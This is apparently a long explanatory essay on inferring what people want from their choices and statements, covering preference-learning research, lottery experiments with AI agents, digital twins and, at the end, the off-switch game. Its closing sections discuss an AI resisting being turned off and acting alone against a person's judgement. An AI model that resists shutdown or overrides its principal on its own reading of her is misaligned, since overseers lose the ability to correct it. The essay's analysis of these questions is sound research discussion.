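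Even a modest normative assumption can greatly increase what an observer can infer from behaviour. If we assume only that β is positive and the same for all her bookings, 73 direct flights out of 100 are strong evidence that she values time. The observer needs to assume only enough to connect what she does with what she wants, so the theorem doesn't require him to assume the answer in advance.

Asking her doesn't avoid the need for such an assumption. Her answers are part of her policy too, and there is a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants. When we take someone at her word about whether she meant to buy insurance, we make a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one.

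Looking inside a person's head might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has an excellent hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet rather than folding. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by losing to him and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, which give her opposite goals.

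If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour to judge her chances, but only if we knew that a variable named "cards" really stood for the cards. Brains have no named variables, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each pattern of activity represents. In practice, we would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, and rely on the assumptions we already make about people.

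Different assumptions can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same purchase. If people buy something after seeing a manipulative advertisement, a machine may infer that they like it, much as a website may treat the time people spend on it as a sign of what they want. But it could equally infer from the same sales figures that the advertisement led them to act against their preferences.

People judge each other's preferences and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. That seems right, but agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are true. Ruth and all her friends might misjudge Tom because they all assume that nobody sincerely wants to please his own father.

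### Building in known biases

An observer can express some of these assumptions as a model of the mistakes people are known to make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. It models temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d steps in the future by 1 + kd. A larger k means a more impatient person.

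Suppose k is 1 and each step is a minute. A woman sets out for a vegetarian cafe seven minutes away, and will pass a doughnut shop after five. A doughnut would give her a pleasure of 10 at once and a regret of −6 a minute later, for a total of 4. A meal at the cafe would give her 4 at once and 4 a minute later, for a total of 8. When she sets out, the two are worth:

Cafe: 4/8 + 4/9 = 0.94

Doughnut: 10/6 − 6/7 = 0.81

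So she heads for the cafe. By the time she reaches the doughnut shop, they are worth:

Cafe: 4/3 + 4/4 = 2.33

Doughnut: 10/1 − 6/2 = 7

So she goes into the doughnut shop. An observer who allows only for random slips may conclude that she prefers doughnuts. If he allows for hyperbolic discounting, he can explain why she took the road to the cafe and why she didn't get there, as well as why a similar woman who foresaw the temptation might take a longer road that avoided the shop.

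Evans and colleagues tested their model on someone who went for doughnuts twice and once took a longer route to the cafe. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, whereas a model that didn't account for temptation rated a preference for doughnuts as more likely. Evans and colleagues also showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% (about 27 people) thought the person preferred the cafe. This is weak evidence that most people would draw that conclusion. Human judges may also share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues say that researchers need a better standard.

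Their model also includes the normative assumption that the totals of 8 and 4 reflect what the woman really prefers and that her impatience is an error. Bernheim and Rangel would leave the cafe and the doughnut unranked, like the fruit chosen for next Tuesday and the cake chosen on the day.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes other kinds of mistake, made by people who plan only a few steps ahead, confuse their goal with a similar one, or do things they never planned. Someone like this might lock herself out by leaving without her keys, and an observer who didn't allow for such mistakes might conclude that she wanted to be outside.

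Mistakes can even make a person's values easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan give the example of someone who can collect one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about which she prefers. An overoptimistic person risks going for the larger one. But this helps only if the observer knows she is overoptimistic. Chan and colleagues found that treating systematic biases as random noise could seriously harm the inference, while identifying the right type of bias often helped even when its assumed strength was wrong.

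### Learning the biases from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. The interviewer Daniel Filan (2020), introducing a conversation with the computer scientist Rohin Shah, remarked that we could program a machine with exactly how people fall short of their goals, "except that we don't know that either". Shah had tried to get a machine to learn the biases and the goals together.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes she is simply impatient might conclude that she enjoys writing late into the night. A machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

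Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from how she plans, so Rohin Shah and colleagues added assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They then tried adding either the assumption that the machine knows what she wants in some of the tasks or the assumption that her planning is close to optimal. They tested these on simulated people who moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, while others were impatient, overconfident or too cautious, and half of them also acted with some randomness. A neural network learned how they planned, and the machine guessed what they wanted. The researchers then measured how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on that guess.

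A machine that assumed perfect planning collected 67% on average, and one that assumed the noisy-choice rule collected 80%. A machine that was given some of the goals collected 90%. One that started by assuming near-optimal planning, then adjusted both its planner and its rewards, collected 86%. Without that starting assumption, the same method collected only about 3%.

The last machine was nevertheless the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls in the grid, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of people who planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-optimal planning. As the theorem would lead us to expect, the machine had found a combination of planner and rewards that predicted behaviour well but was almost useless as an account of what anyone wanted.

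Shah and colleagues were fairly pessimistic about their method because the neural network planned poorly. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning calculation got 98%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. But the results are a little more encouraging across all the simulated people, where the exact calculation averaged only 72% because it did very badly with some of those who acted randomly. The networks date from 2019, and better ones might reduce the loss, but the method would still need a starting assumption. The study also included no real people.

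In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), Paul Christiano argues that more data and better algorithms would not be enough to infer what a person wants from their behaviour. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table that lists what a person would do after any possible series of observations. He thinks nobody knows how to get from that table to even a rough account of what the person wants.

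Christiano accepts that simple assumptions about error work well in narrow tasks, such as driving. He is more worried about tasks like designing a city, where we would want a machine to outperform any human expert. Predicting perfectly what an expert would do only lets the machine copy the expert. To do better, it needs a way to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour to discard, so he calls the model of human error "the main affair". He also suspects that cognitive scientists might eventually say the question wasn't well defined.

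Christiano's argument is strongest against the hope that a better predictor will automatically be a better judge of values. It shows that we can't use predictive accuracy, the usual test, to tell whether a model of human error is good enough, but it leaves open whether someone could write such a model.

### When the observer has the wrong model

Any model of a person will be wrong in some ways, so it matters how badly the errors affect the conclusion. Steinhardt and Evans, in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), describe several cases that could badly mislead an observer. A man walks to a cafe that has already closed, and an observer who thinks the man knew it was closed concludes that he wanted a walk. A woman keeps forgetting her passwords, and the observer concludes that she likes resetting them.

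In another calculation, someone has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. If the observer allows only for random slips, then after six days he is very confident that she doesn't care about finishing. If he also allows for hyperbolic discounting, he never becomes confident of this, because people often put off things they care about.

Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether an observer has understood what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. One who understands her goal should do slightly better, but if he makes a few small errors about how she pursues it, his predictions may be less accurate than those of the observer who misunderstood her.

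In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a small error in an observer's model of a person's behaviour can produce a large error in the rewards he infers. Suppose someone chooses a point on a dial. The observer's model of her is almost perfect, but if her values were at one extreme, she would be a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a point in one tiny interval. The interval is so small that this makes almost no difference to her behaviour overall. But if the one choice the observer sees falls inside it, he can be completely wrong about what she values.

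This example is deliberately perverse, and Hong and colleagues also found a more reassuring result. If the person's behaviour responds smoothly to her values, then on average:

(error in the inferred rewards)² ≤ (2 / c) × (error in the model)

Here c depends on how sharply her behaviour changes with her values. The error in the model is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from hers, and halving it halves the upper limit on the squared error in the rewards. The main condition is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes her turn away from it. If she already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should not lead her to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues admit that this condition fails in some simple cases.

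The researchers tested the idea on a computer game in which players land a spacecraft. They pooled the play of ten people, who tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and tried to infer the pad's position from it. As they made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the researchers had set the goal themselves. They also assumed throughout that exactly one reward function was right, which Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't establish.

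In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate asked the stricter question of which errors would leave the observer's ranking of all possible ways of behaving exactly right. An observer who assumes the noisy-choice rule still gets the ranking right if he has the wrong value of β, but not if he makes any other kind of mistake. If he assumes perfect choice, essentially any mistake can make the ranking wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a related model in which people are rewarded for varying their behaviour. These results don't contradict Hong and colleagues, because an observer can have nearly the right numbers and still put two similar options in the wrong order.

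A wrong β does little harm here, even though the decision to overrule the traveller depended on it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps to explain why. Misjudging how random a person's choices are has the same effect as multiplying all her rewards by the same number. Suppose her true β is 0.5 and a direct flight is worth +1 to her. With enough bookings, an observer who sets β at 1 will estimate its value at +0.5. He will correctly conclude that she prefers direct flights, but he will think she cares half as much as she does.

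This doesn't matter if he only wants to rank her flights, but it does if he has seen only three bookings, or if he has to weigh her bookings against something else, such as her request for the cheapest ticket or another passenger's wish to take the last seat. The result also depends on β being positive, because multiplying her rewards by a negative number would reverse all her preferences.

### People who are still learning what they like

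All these methods assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same, but someone who has just started watching films may not yet know that she likes thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from her choices while she is still learning what she likes. She finds out how much she enjoys each film by watching it, while the observer sees only which films she watched.

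The first assumption is only that the person learns well enough for her average loss from not choosing the best option to shrink towards zero. The observer can then simply predict that she most likes whatever she chose last. Over time, his total loss from this rule is at most slightly more than hers. But his predictions always lag one step behind her choices, so this doesn't support the claim that he knows her taste better than she does.

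They also prove that under this assumption no method can reliably recover how much she likes everything else. For example, if two women have both settled on thrillers and stopped watching comedies, their choices look the same even if one quite enjoys comedies and the other can't stand them.

The observer can do better if she keeps choosing with some randomness and her own estimates of what she likes become accurate. If she still watches a comedy now and then, he can count how often and work out how much she likes comedies compared with thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that he knows β, which he needs to turn these counts into rewards. If he doesn't know it, he can't tell whether she watches comedies because she likes them nearly as much as thrillers or because she pays little attention to what she puts on.

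## Statements and choices compared as evidence for a machine

A woman who is finding out that she likes thrillers could also tell the machine so. She could add things that her viewing history would never show, such as that she puts on comedies only when her brother visits. But people leave a lot out of their descriptions, as the traveller did when she asked for the cheapest flight, so a machine might learn more from a few of their choices. In an experiment with lotteries, Ellis and Huang tested whether descriptions or choices work better.

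### Thirteen choices and a written instruction

In early 2026, Ellis and Huang asked American adults to make 13 choices, each between two lotteries. One pair offered a guaranteed sum or an 80% chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote an instruction, in their own words, for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Then they made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions. At the end, the researchers drew one lottery at random and paid out on it. Either the person or an agent might have chosen it, so people had a good reason to write a helpful instruction.

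The researchers excluded 23 people who had pasted in text and six whose instructions were useless, leaving 267. For each remaining person, they set up several agents using Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 and gave each agent different information about the person. An agent's match rate is the share of the 13 later choices that it predicted correctly.

| What the agent had | Match rate |
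|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The choices beat the instruction by three percentage points. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Most of the score did not depend on information about the individual, since an agent given no information about her matched 65% of her answers. The instruction added about 0.8 correct answers to that baseline, and the choices added about 1.2. The task also did not need a language model, since a standard economic model that used the noisy-choice rule matched 75%.

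An agent needed only two choices to do as well as one given the instruction, as long as the choices were not easy. Easy choices were less useful, presumably because nearly everyone makes them the same way.

The agent with the choices and the agent with the instruction disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Each question had only two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. A three-point gap in accuracy therefore means that the agent with the choices was right in about 56% of the disagreements and the agent with the instruction in about 44%, since 0.25 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.03. So when the two kinds of evidence conflict, a machine has only a weak reason to go with the choices.

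Ellis and Huang also gave both kinds of evidence to a single agent. When the two conflicted, Claude followed the instruction 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think this fits known differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI train their models. The two models differed in how much weight they gave to what people said and what they did, and the people they were acting for had not set those weights.

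### Why the instructions did worse

Ellis and Huang conclude that people found it hard to put their preferences into words. Their best evidence is the description Claude wrote from the same 13 choices, using the same directions people had received. An agent with Claude's description did significantly better than one with the person's own instruction, and about as well as one with the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as people's instructions, and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. People were more likely to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

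This does not show that machines in general describe people better than people describe themselves, because GPT-5.4's descriptions produced a match rate of only 71%, no better than the instructions people wrote. GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's descriptions instead, so its weakness was in writing descriptions rather than using them.

Claude succeeded much as the paint-shop assistant did in finding words for the colour of a customer's car. Claude's only evidence about each person was the choices she had made, which she could also see as she wrote. But the customer confirmed that the assistant had found the right words, and nobody asked the people in this experiment whether Claude's description fitted them. They might have rejected it as an account of what they wanted, even though it predicted what they would do.

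The choices worked better for 46% of people and the instruction for 28%, and the two had equal match rates for the rest. About a quarter showed none of the inconsistent patterns that Allais had found in Savage's choices, and for people like these the choices had no significant advantage. Each additional inconsistency lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the instruction but by 2.6 points for the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who break the usual rules of rational choice have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

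People couldn't tell which kind of evidence would serve them better. Before making their later choices, they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly different from chance. 82% chose an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they weren't picking carelessly. Those who trusted their own instruction believed on average that it would do better, but it did worse.

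### Predicting a choice or serving a value

An agent in this experiment was marked right if it predicted what a person would later choose. This is a sensible test for an agent meant to choose as that person would, but it favours choices over statements as evidence. If a woman exaggerates small risks in the first 13 pairs, she will probably do it again in the next 13. An agent that learns from her choices will copy the mistake and match her later answers. If she has written "take whichever pays more on average", an agent that obeys her will be marked wrong on those questions, although it may be giving her what she wants.

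This could also explain why the choices had a larger advantage among inconsistent people. Their preferences may be more complicated, or they may make more mistakes, which show up in their choices but not in their instructions. The match rates fit either explanation. To tell which is right, researchers could show people the questions on which the two agents disagreed, explain what each option was worth, and ask which agent they would rather have had. This would rely on the normative assumption that people judge better after such an explanation, but many of them would probably accept that.

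Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases in which people's statements and choices diverge because they lack self-control or want to look good, and note that it may then be unclear what a person truly prefers. Lotteries are an unusually favourable case for learning from choices because they offer little temptation and little to be embarrassed about.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) named the wider difficulty in *The inversion problem*. According to *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a system can model people's behaviour without modelling the mental state behind it. Suppose a student has a chatbot do her homework every week. A system that learns only from what she does will offer to do next week's as well. But she may very much want to learn the subject and have taken on so many commitments that she never has a free evening. To help her,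 the system would have to infer her reasons from her behaviour, which has more than one possible explanation.

### What people click on

Social media companies face this problem on a very large scale, because they often decide what to show people from what they have clicked on, watched or shared. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) compared the stated preferences of 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 with their reactions to posts. Each participant had a minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources, but did not react significantly more often to posts from such sources.

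The study can't show how common such a gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one. Their definition was also rather broad. A person had a gap if she reacted to an unreliable kind of post and then gave that kind one coin or none, but ten coins shared equally among eight posts come to only 1.25 each, so it is unsurprising that 34 of the 38 people they measured had a gap.

It is also unclear whether the coins or the clicks better reflected what these people valued. The researchers had asked for an instinctive reaction in one task and a considered judgement in the other, and people may divide their coins in a way that makes them look well informed. To reduce this problem, the researchers had participants arrange 15 more posts for one of three invented people, such as a 24-year-old activist or an undecided 18-year-old. Most put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds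 resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and participants considered their own feeds more satisfying. But they were judging what would be good for an imaginary person, and nobody had to use the feeds over time.

Clicks are sometimes poor evidence of what a person wants. One participant once liked a post about a conspiracy theory. The platform treated the like as a request for more and showed them many similar posts, which they didn't want.

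A feed can also fail to reflect people's values for a reason unrelated to evidence. A company funded by advertisements profits when people keep scrolling, so it might still rank posts by engagement even if it knew exactly what each person wanted to read. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what people can do about such a platform. In his mathematical model, a person's deliberate side decides whether to start on something, and her impulsive side determines how long she continues.

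Suppose a woman wants calm music while she works, but also loves a singer whose songs distract her. Each time the platform plays calm music she gets a benefit of 10. Each time it plays the singer she gets 8, but she listens for twice as long. Most other listeners like the singer, so that is what the platform plays. If she refuses to listen, she gets nothing this time. But the platform then has evidence that it will gain no listening time by playing her the singer, and it switches to calm music. Let γ be the weight she gives to each recommendation compared with the one before it. Her totals are:

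Always accept the singer: 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8 / (1 − γ)

Refuse once, then get calm music: 0 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10γ / (1 − γ)

She does better by refusing only if 10γ > 8, so γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which here must be longer than five recommendations. If she looks less far ahead, she accepts the singer, and her listening history looks just like that of someone who wants nothing else.

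Shirali finds that a small button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it cost the listener some effort and gave her nothing in return. If it cost her 1, the horizon she needed would fall to:

(10 − (8 × 0.5 − 1)) / (10 − 8) = 3.5

The 0.5 is there because she listens to calm music for half as long as she listens to the singer. The button lets her show what kind of listener she is without always having to turn the singer off.

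The model includes no data about real listeners and assumes they know what is good for them, but it does show that people can use a choice to send a message. If the woman turns off a singer she loves so that the platform plays something else, an observer who treats the choice as a sign of her taste will conclude she dislikes the singer.

### Digital copies of individuals

Some researchers have tried to give a language model enough information about a person to answer new questions as she would. They call the result a digital twin. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes an encouraging early study in which Park and colleagues (2024) made twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins had a relative accuracy of 85% on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

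Relative accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Suppose a woman answers some questions and gives the same answers 80% of the time when asked again later. If her twin matches 68% of her answers, its relative accuracy is 68 / 80, or 85%. This allowance is reasonable because some of her answers depend on her mood, so nobody could predict them all.

An observer could score above 100% on this measure. If the woman says "yes" to a question 70% of the time, two of her own answers will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A twin that always answers "yes" will match her answer 70% of the time. It would predict her answers better than she repeats them, without knowing anything about her mind that she doesn't.

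A twin can also have a high relative accuracy while having learnt little about the individual. Peng and colleagues tested this with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They gave each person's answers to the language model GPT-4.1, which acted as that person's twin, and then put new questions to both the person and the twin. The new questions covered 164 outcomes in 19 studies, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

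Accuracy was measured by how far each twin's answer was from the person's. For example, a twin that answers 6 on a 1-to-7 scale when the person answers 5 is wrong by a sixth of the scale, so it scores 0.83. A second measure was how well the twins' answers to each question correlated with people's real answers, which shows whether the twins reflected the differences between people.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
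|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of answers did not make the twins significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did, but they made the twins somewhat better at ranking people. Like friends' ratings of intelligence, the twins' answers can put people in the right order without being close to the truth about any of them. The correlation of 0.2 is still weak. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to copy.

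The other models and settings that Peng and colleagues tested raised the average correlation to 0.23 at most, although newer models may do better. Park and colleagues had reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting which statements nearly everyone agrees with. Forer's students approved of his identical portraits for much the same reason.

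Both studies judged the twins against people's own answers, so a twin counted as wrong even where a person might prefer its answer to her own. In one study, Peng and colleagues tested whether people tend to stay with an option selected for them in advance. The twins did not show this effect. A woman who learnt that a pre-ticked box had swayed her might well wish she had answered like her twin. But the twin's answer would have matched her wish by luck, because the twins tended to answer like well-informed and rational people whoever they were copying.

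A good way to test whether a system knows a particular person is to give it information about someone else and see whether its predictions get worse. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) did this with American and British answers to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The system inferred a profile of each person's values from some of her answers and used it to predict others. Its predictions were 8.7 percentage points more accurate with the right person's profile than with someone else's. When the system chose which questions to ask, it could stop after 6% of the questionnaire and keep 94% of the gain from a full set of answers. So, as with the lotteries, a few well-chosen questions can be nearly as useful as many. But the system was predicting what people would say they valued, so it could predict a person's answers accurately even if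 she consistently misdescribed herself.

### Guessing at motives from a computer screen

Zhao and colleagues aimed for something more like Ruth's understanding of Tom. Their system takes screenshots of a person's computer for several days, and a language model turns these into plain observations of what she did. A second model then groups observations that seem to conflict or to form a pattern, and suggests a motive for each group. An observation can belong to several groups. Finally, the system combines the motives from different days and looks for ones that recur.

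In one example, Amy asks a chatbot to make her academic paper more theoretical, then rejects the new draft as "too pretentious". The system links this to other things she has done and infers that she wants to seem sophisticated but worries that people will find her inaccessible. A summary of her behaviour would show only that she rejected the draft.

Nine people rated such inferences about themselves, along with more factual statements from an earlier system. They used a scale from −3 to 3 to rate whether each statement was accurate and whether it revealed something important about who they were. The inferred motives averaged 1.17 for importance, compared with −0.37 for the factual statements. The averages for accuracy were 1.30 and 1.72. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but a study of nine people could easily miss a real difference.

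Some participants found the results striking. One thought that a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion, and wanted to send the list to her husband. But people were equally impressed by Forer's portraits, and some of these inferences, such as that a participant "is motivated by observing peers' progress", could fit almost anyone who works at a computer. Zhao and colleagues could check for this as Xu and colleagues did, by mixing in inferences about other participants and seeing whether people rated the ones about themselves as more accurate.

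The system also faces Freud's difficulty, because it is meant to tell people things they hadn't realised. It inferred that one woman browsed social media or booked personal appointments when she felt under pressure at work, and she disagreed. Zhao and colleagues count this as an error. They are probably right, but if a participant's denial is enough to make an inference wrong, the system can never be shown to be right when the person disagrees, and its only successes will be inferences that people accept once they hear them.

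In a second study, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Some proposals drew on the inferred motives and others only on facts about the task. Participants rated the proposals based on motives higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 versus 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and rated both kinds equally useful for the task. This is better evidence than agreement with a description, because a person who agrees with a flattering description can still reject a proposal that follows from it. But participants rated only proposals, and their needs might have looked different to them once an agent had acted.

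The system's most revealing mistake concerned a man who spent time cooking with friends. It inferred that the cooking was in tension with his research and that this tension was bad for him. He agreed about the tension but not that it was harmful, though he briefly wondered whether he cooked too much. The screenshots may have shown how he divided his time, but the system added its own assumption about how he ought to divide it.

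Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, used 3,000 invented cases to test whether machines can infer unstated preferences. In a typical case, a woman who doesn't like to share her real-time location asks how to keep her family updated. A machine might suggest a service that sends her location only when she arrives. Li and colleagues think this misses a deeper wish for privacy and autonomy. That would be true of some people, but another woman might only be afraid that a stranger could follow her, and be happy with the service. Because the woman in the case is invented, nobody can ask her which she meant. A language model supplied the criticisms and scores that the system learnt from, so the system learnt to match that model's judgments about what people want.

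### Whether a machine needs language

The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that machines can't reliably share people's values unless they can communicate with them in language. His main argument has three premises:

1. Getting a machine to act on people's values is a principal-agent problem.
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about a lack of shared information, not about conflicting aims.
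3. Language is uniquely good at conveying information in as much detail as anyone needs.

To support the second premise, he points out that conflicting aims need not cause trouble. In the standard economic model, an employer who knows everything her employee knows and does can write a contract that makes it in his interest to do exactly what she wants, however lazy he is. He also points out that trouble can arise without conflict. Suppose one player thinks of a number, and both win a prize if the other player guesses it. They want the same thing, but they will usually fail if the first player can't tell the second the number.

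LaCroix claims that language is necessary, not that it is sufficient, and he accepts that simple signals can work for simple values. In Ellis and Huang's results, an agent could do slightly better with 13 choices than with a written instruction. This doesn't refute LaCroix, because a preference between two lotteries is about as simple as a preference can be, since only the prizes and their probabilities matter. Shirali's button is also a simple signal, and it helps the listener because there is only one thing to convey.

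LaCroix's claim could become impossible to test if its defenders call any value simple once a machine has learnt it without language. A fairer test would use a difficult case chosen in advance. Researchers could show one agent all the flights that a group of travellers had booked, and let a second agent see the same bookings and also talk to the travellers. They would then compare the agents on trips unlike any the travellers had taken before. If the first agent did just as well as the second, the result would seriously weaken LaCroix's claim.

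The lottery results give his third premise some support. Claude's descriptions were in ordinary English and worked about as well as the choices, so English could convey the information that people had failed to put in their own instructions. But most of them couldn't tell that it was missing. The agents in the experiment also couldn't ask questions, whereas a human assistant told to "go for the highest chance" would ask what to do when the prize was very small.

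The second premise fits social media badly. A user could tell a platform exactly what she wants to read, and its owners might still make more money by showing her something else. The employer in LaCroix's model solves this problem with a contract, but users of a free website can't write one. LaCroix notes that the economic model is an idealisation. More information would help only if the company wanted to act on it, so the conflict of aims matters at least as much here as the lack of information.

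The example of the man who liked cooking supports LaCroix better than any of the match rates do. He could explain in a sentence that his cooking did compete with his research and that he didn't think this was a problem. His choices probably could not have conveyed this, since he would have gone on cooking whether he regretted it or not. He could have given the inference a low rating, but that would not have shown whether the system was wrong about how he spent his evenings or about whether he minded.

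## When a machine should act on its own reading of a person

Suppose Ruth is right, and Tom is applying to law school to please their father. She still shouldn't log into his account and withdraw the application. He could reasonably be furious if she did, even if he later agreed with her about his motives. Her knowledge gives her a good reason to talk to him. Whether it justifies doing more depends on how much harm she would do if she were wrong, and on whose decision it is.

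A machine that books flights or manages savings faces this question far more often than Ruth does, because people use it to act for them. We also can't assume that it is trying to help, as we can with Ruth.

### Understanding what someone wants without pursuing it

A machine could be very good at working out what people mean without doing what they mean. Similarly, a travel agent on commission may know that a traveller would hate a thirty-hour layover and sell it to her anyway because the airline pays him more. Understanding her even helps him make the sale, because he knows what not to mention.

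Oleg Trott's *Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes telling a very capable language model, in plain English, to do what a particular person would have wanted it to do after careful thought. Trott expects the machine to understand this goal better as it becomes more intelligent. The goal is an idealised preference, and one commenter pointed out that Trott had reinvented a single-person version of Yudkowsky's proposal.

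Another commenter objected that a model trained only to predict text would not pursue the goal. It would write whatever is most likely to follow those words on the internet. Given the heading "Notes From a Prompt Factory", a good predictor would write fiction, because such headings normally introduce fiction, and a better predictor would be even more likely to do so. This objection is weaker against today's assistants, which developers train further to carry out requests. But choosing a goal for a machine is still a different task from building one that reliably pursues it. Trott's argument is mainly about whether the machine would understand the goal.

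Trott also says the machine might resist being turned off, depending on whether it thought the person would have wanted it to. But the person might be pressing the switch at that moment, and the machine would have to decide whether this was good evidence of what she wanted.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model of this decision. The robot's only goal is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, leaving her no chance to stop it. It can tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

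Suppose a machine is thinking of moving a woman's savings into a new fund. It believes there is a 0.6 probability that the move is worth +10 to her, and that otherwise it is worth −20. If it acts at once, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

If it waits, and she is a perfect judge of what is good for her, she will allow a good move and stop a bad one:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If she makes the wrong decision a fifth of the time, she will allow 80% of good moves and 20% of bad ones:

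0.6 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.2 × (−20) = 3.2

The machine should still wait, because her decision is evidence of whether the move is good. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

If the machine now puts the probability of a good move at 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting for a judge who errs a fifth of the time is worth 7.4, so the machine acts without her. With this judge, it does better to act alone whenever its probability is above 8/9, or about 0.89. It would never gain by bypassing a perfect judge, and waiting for one in this case would be worth 9.5.

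If the machine's estimate of 0.95 is correct, it is right to act alone, which gains 1.1 more than waiting. But if the true probability is 0.6, acting alone yields −2 and waiting yields 3.2, so the machine loses 5.2 by acting. If the true probability is 0.6 in more than about 17% of the cases where the machine estimates 0.95, its designer should make it wait every time it gives that estimate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve:

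Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here Δ is how much better waiting is than the best alternative. μ is the machine's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. r is how steeply the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and c is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine therefore has more reason to wait when it is unsure and her decisions follow her interests closely. If her decisions don't follow her interests at all, r is zero and waiting can't help.

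A machine shouldn't wait for some people's approval before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so it would be irresponsible to give him an off switch. But a machine that rates an adult's judgement poorly could apply the same reasoning to her.

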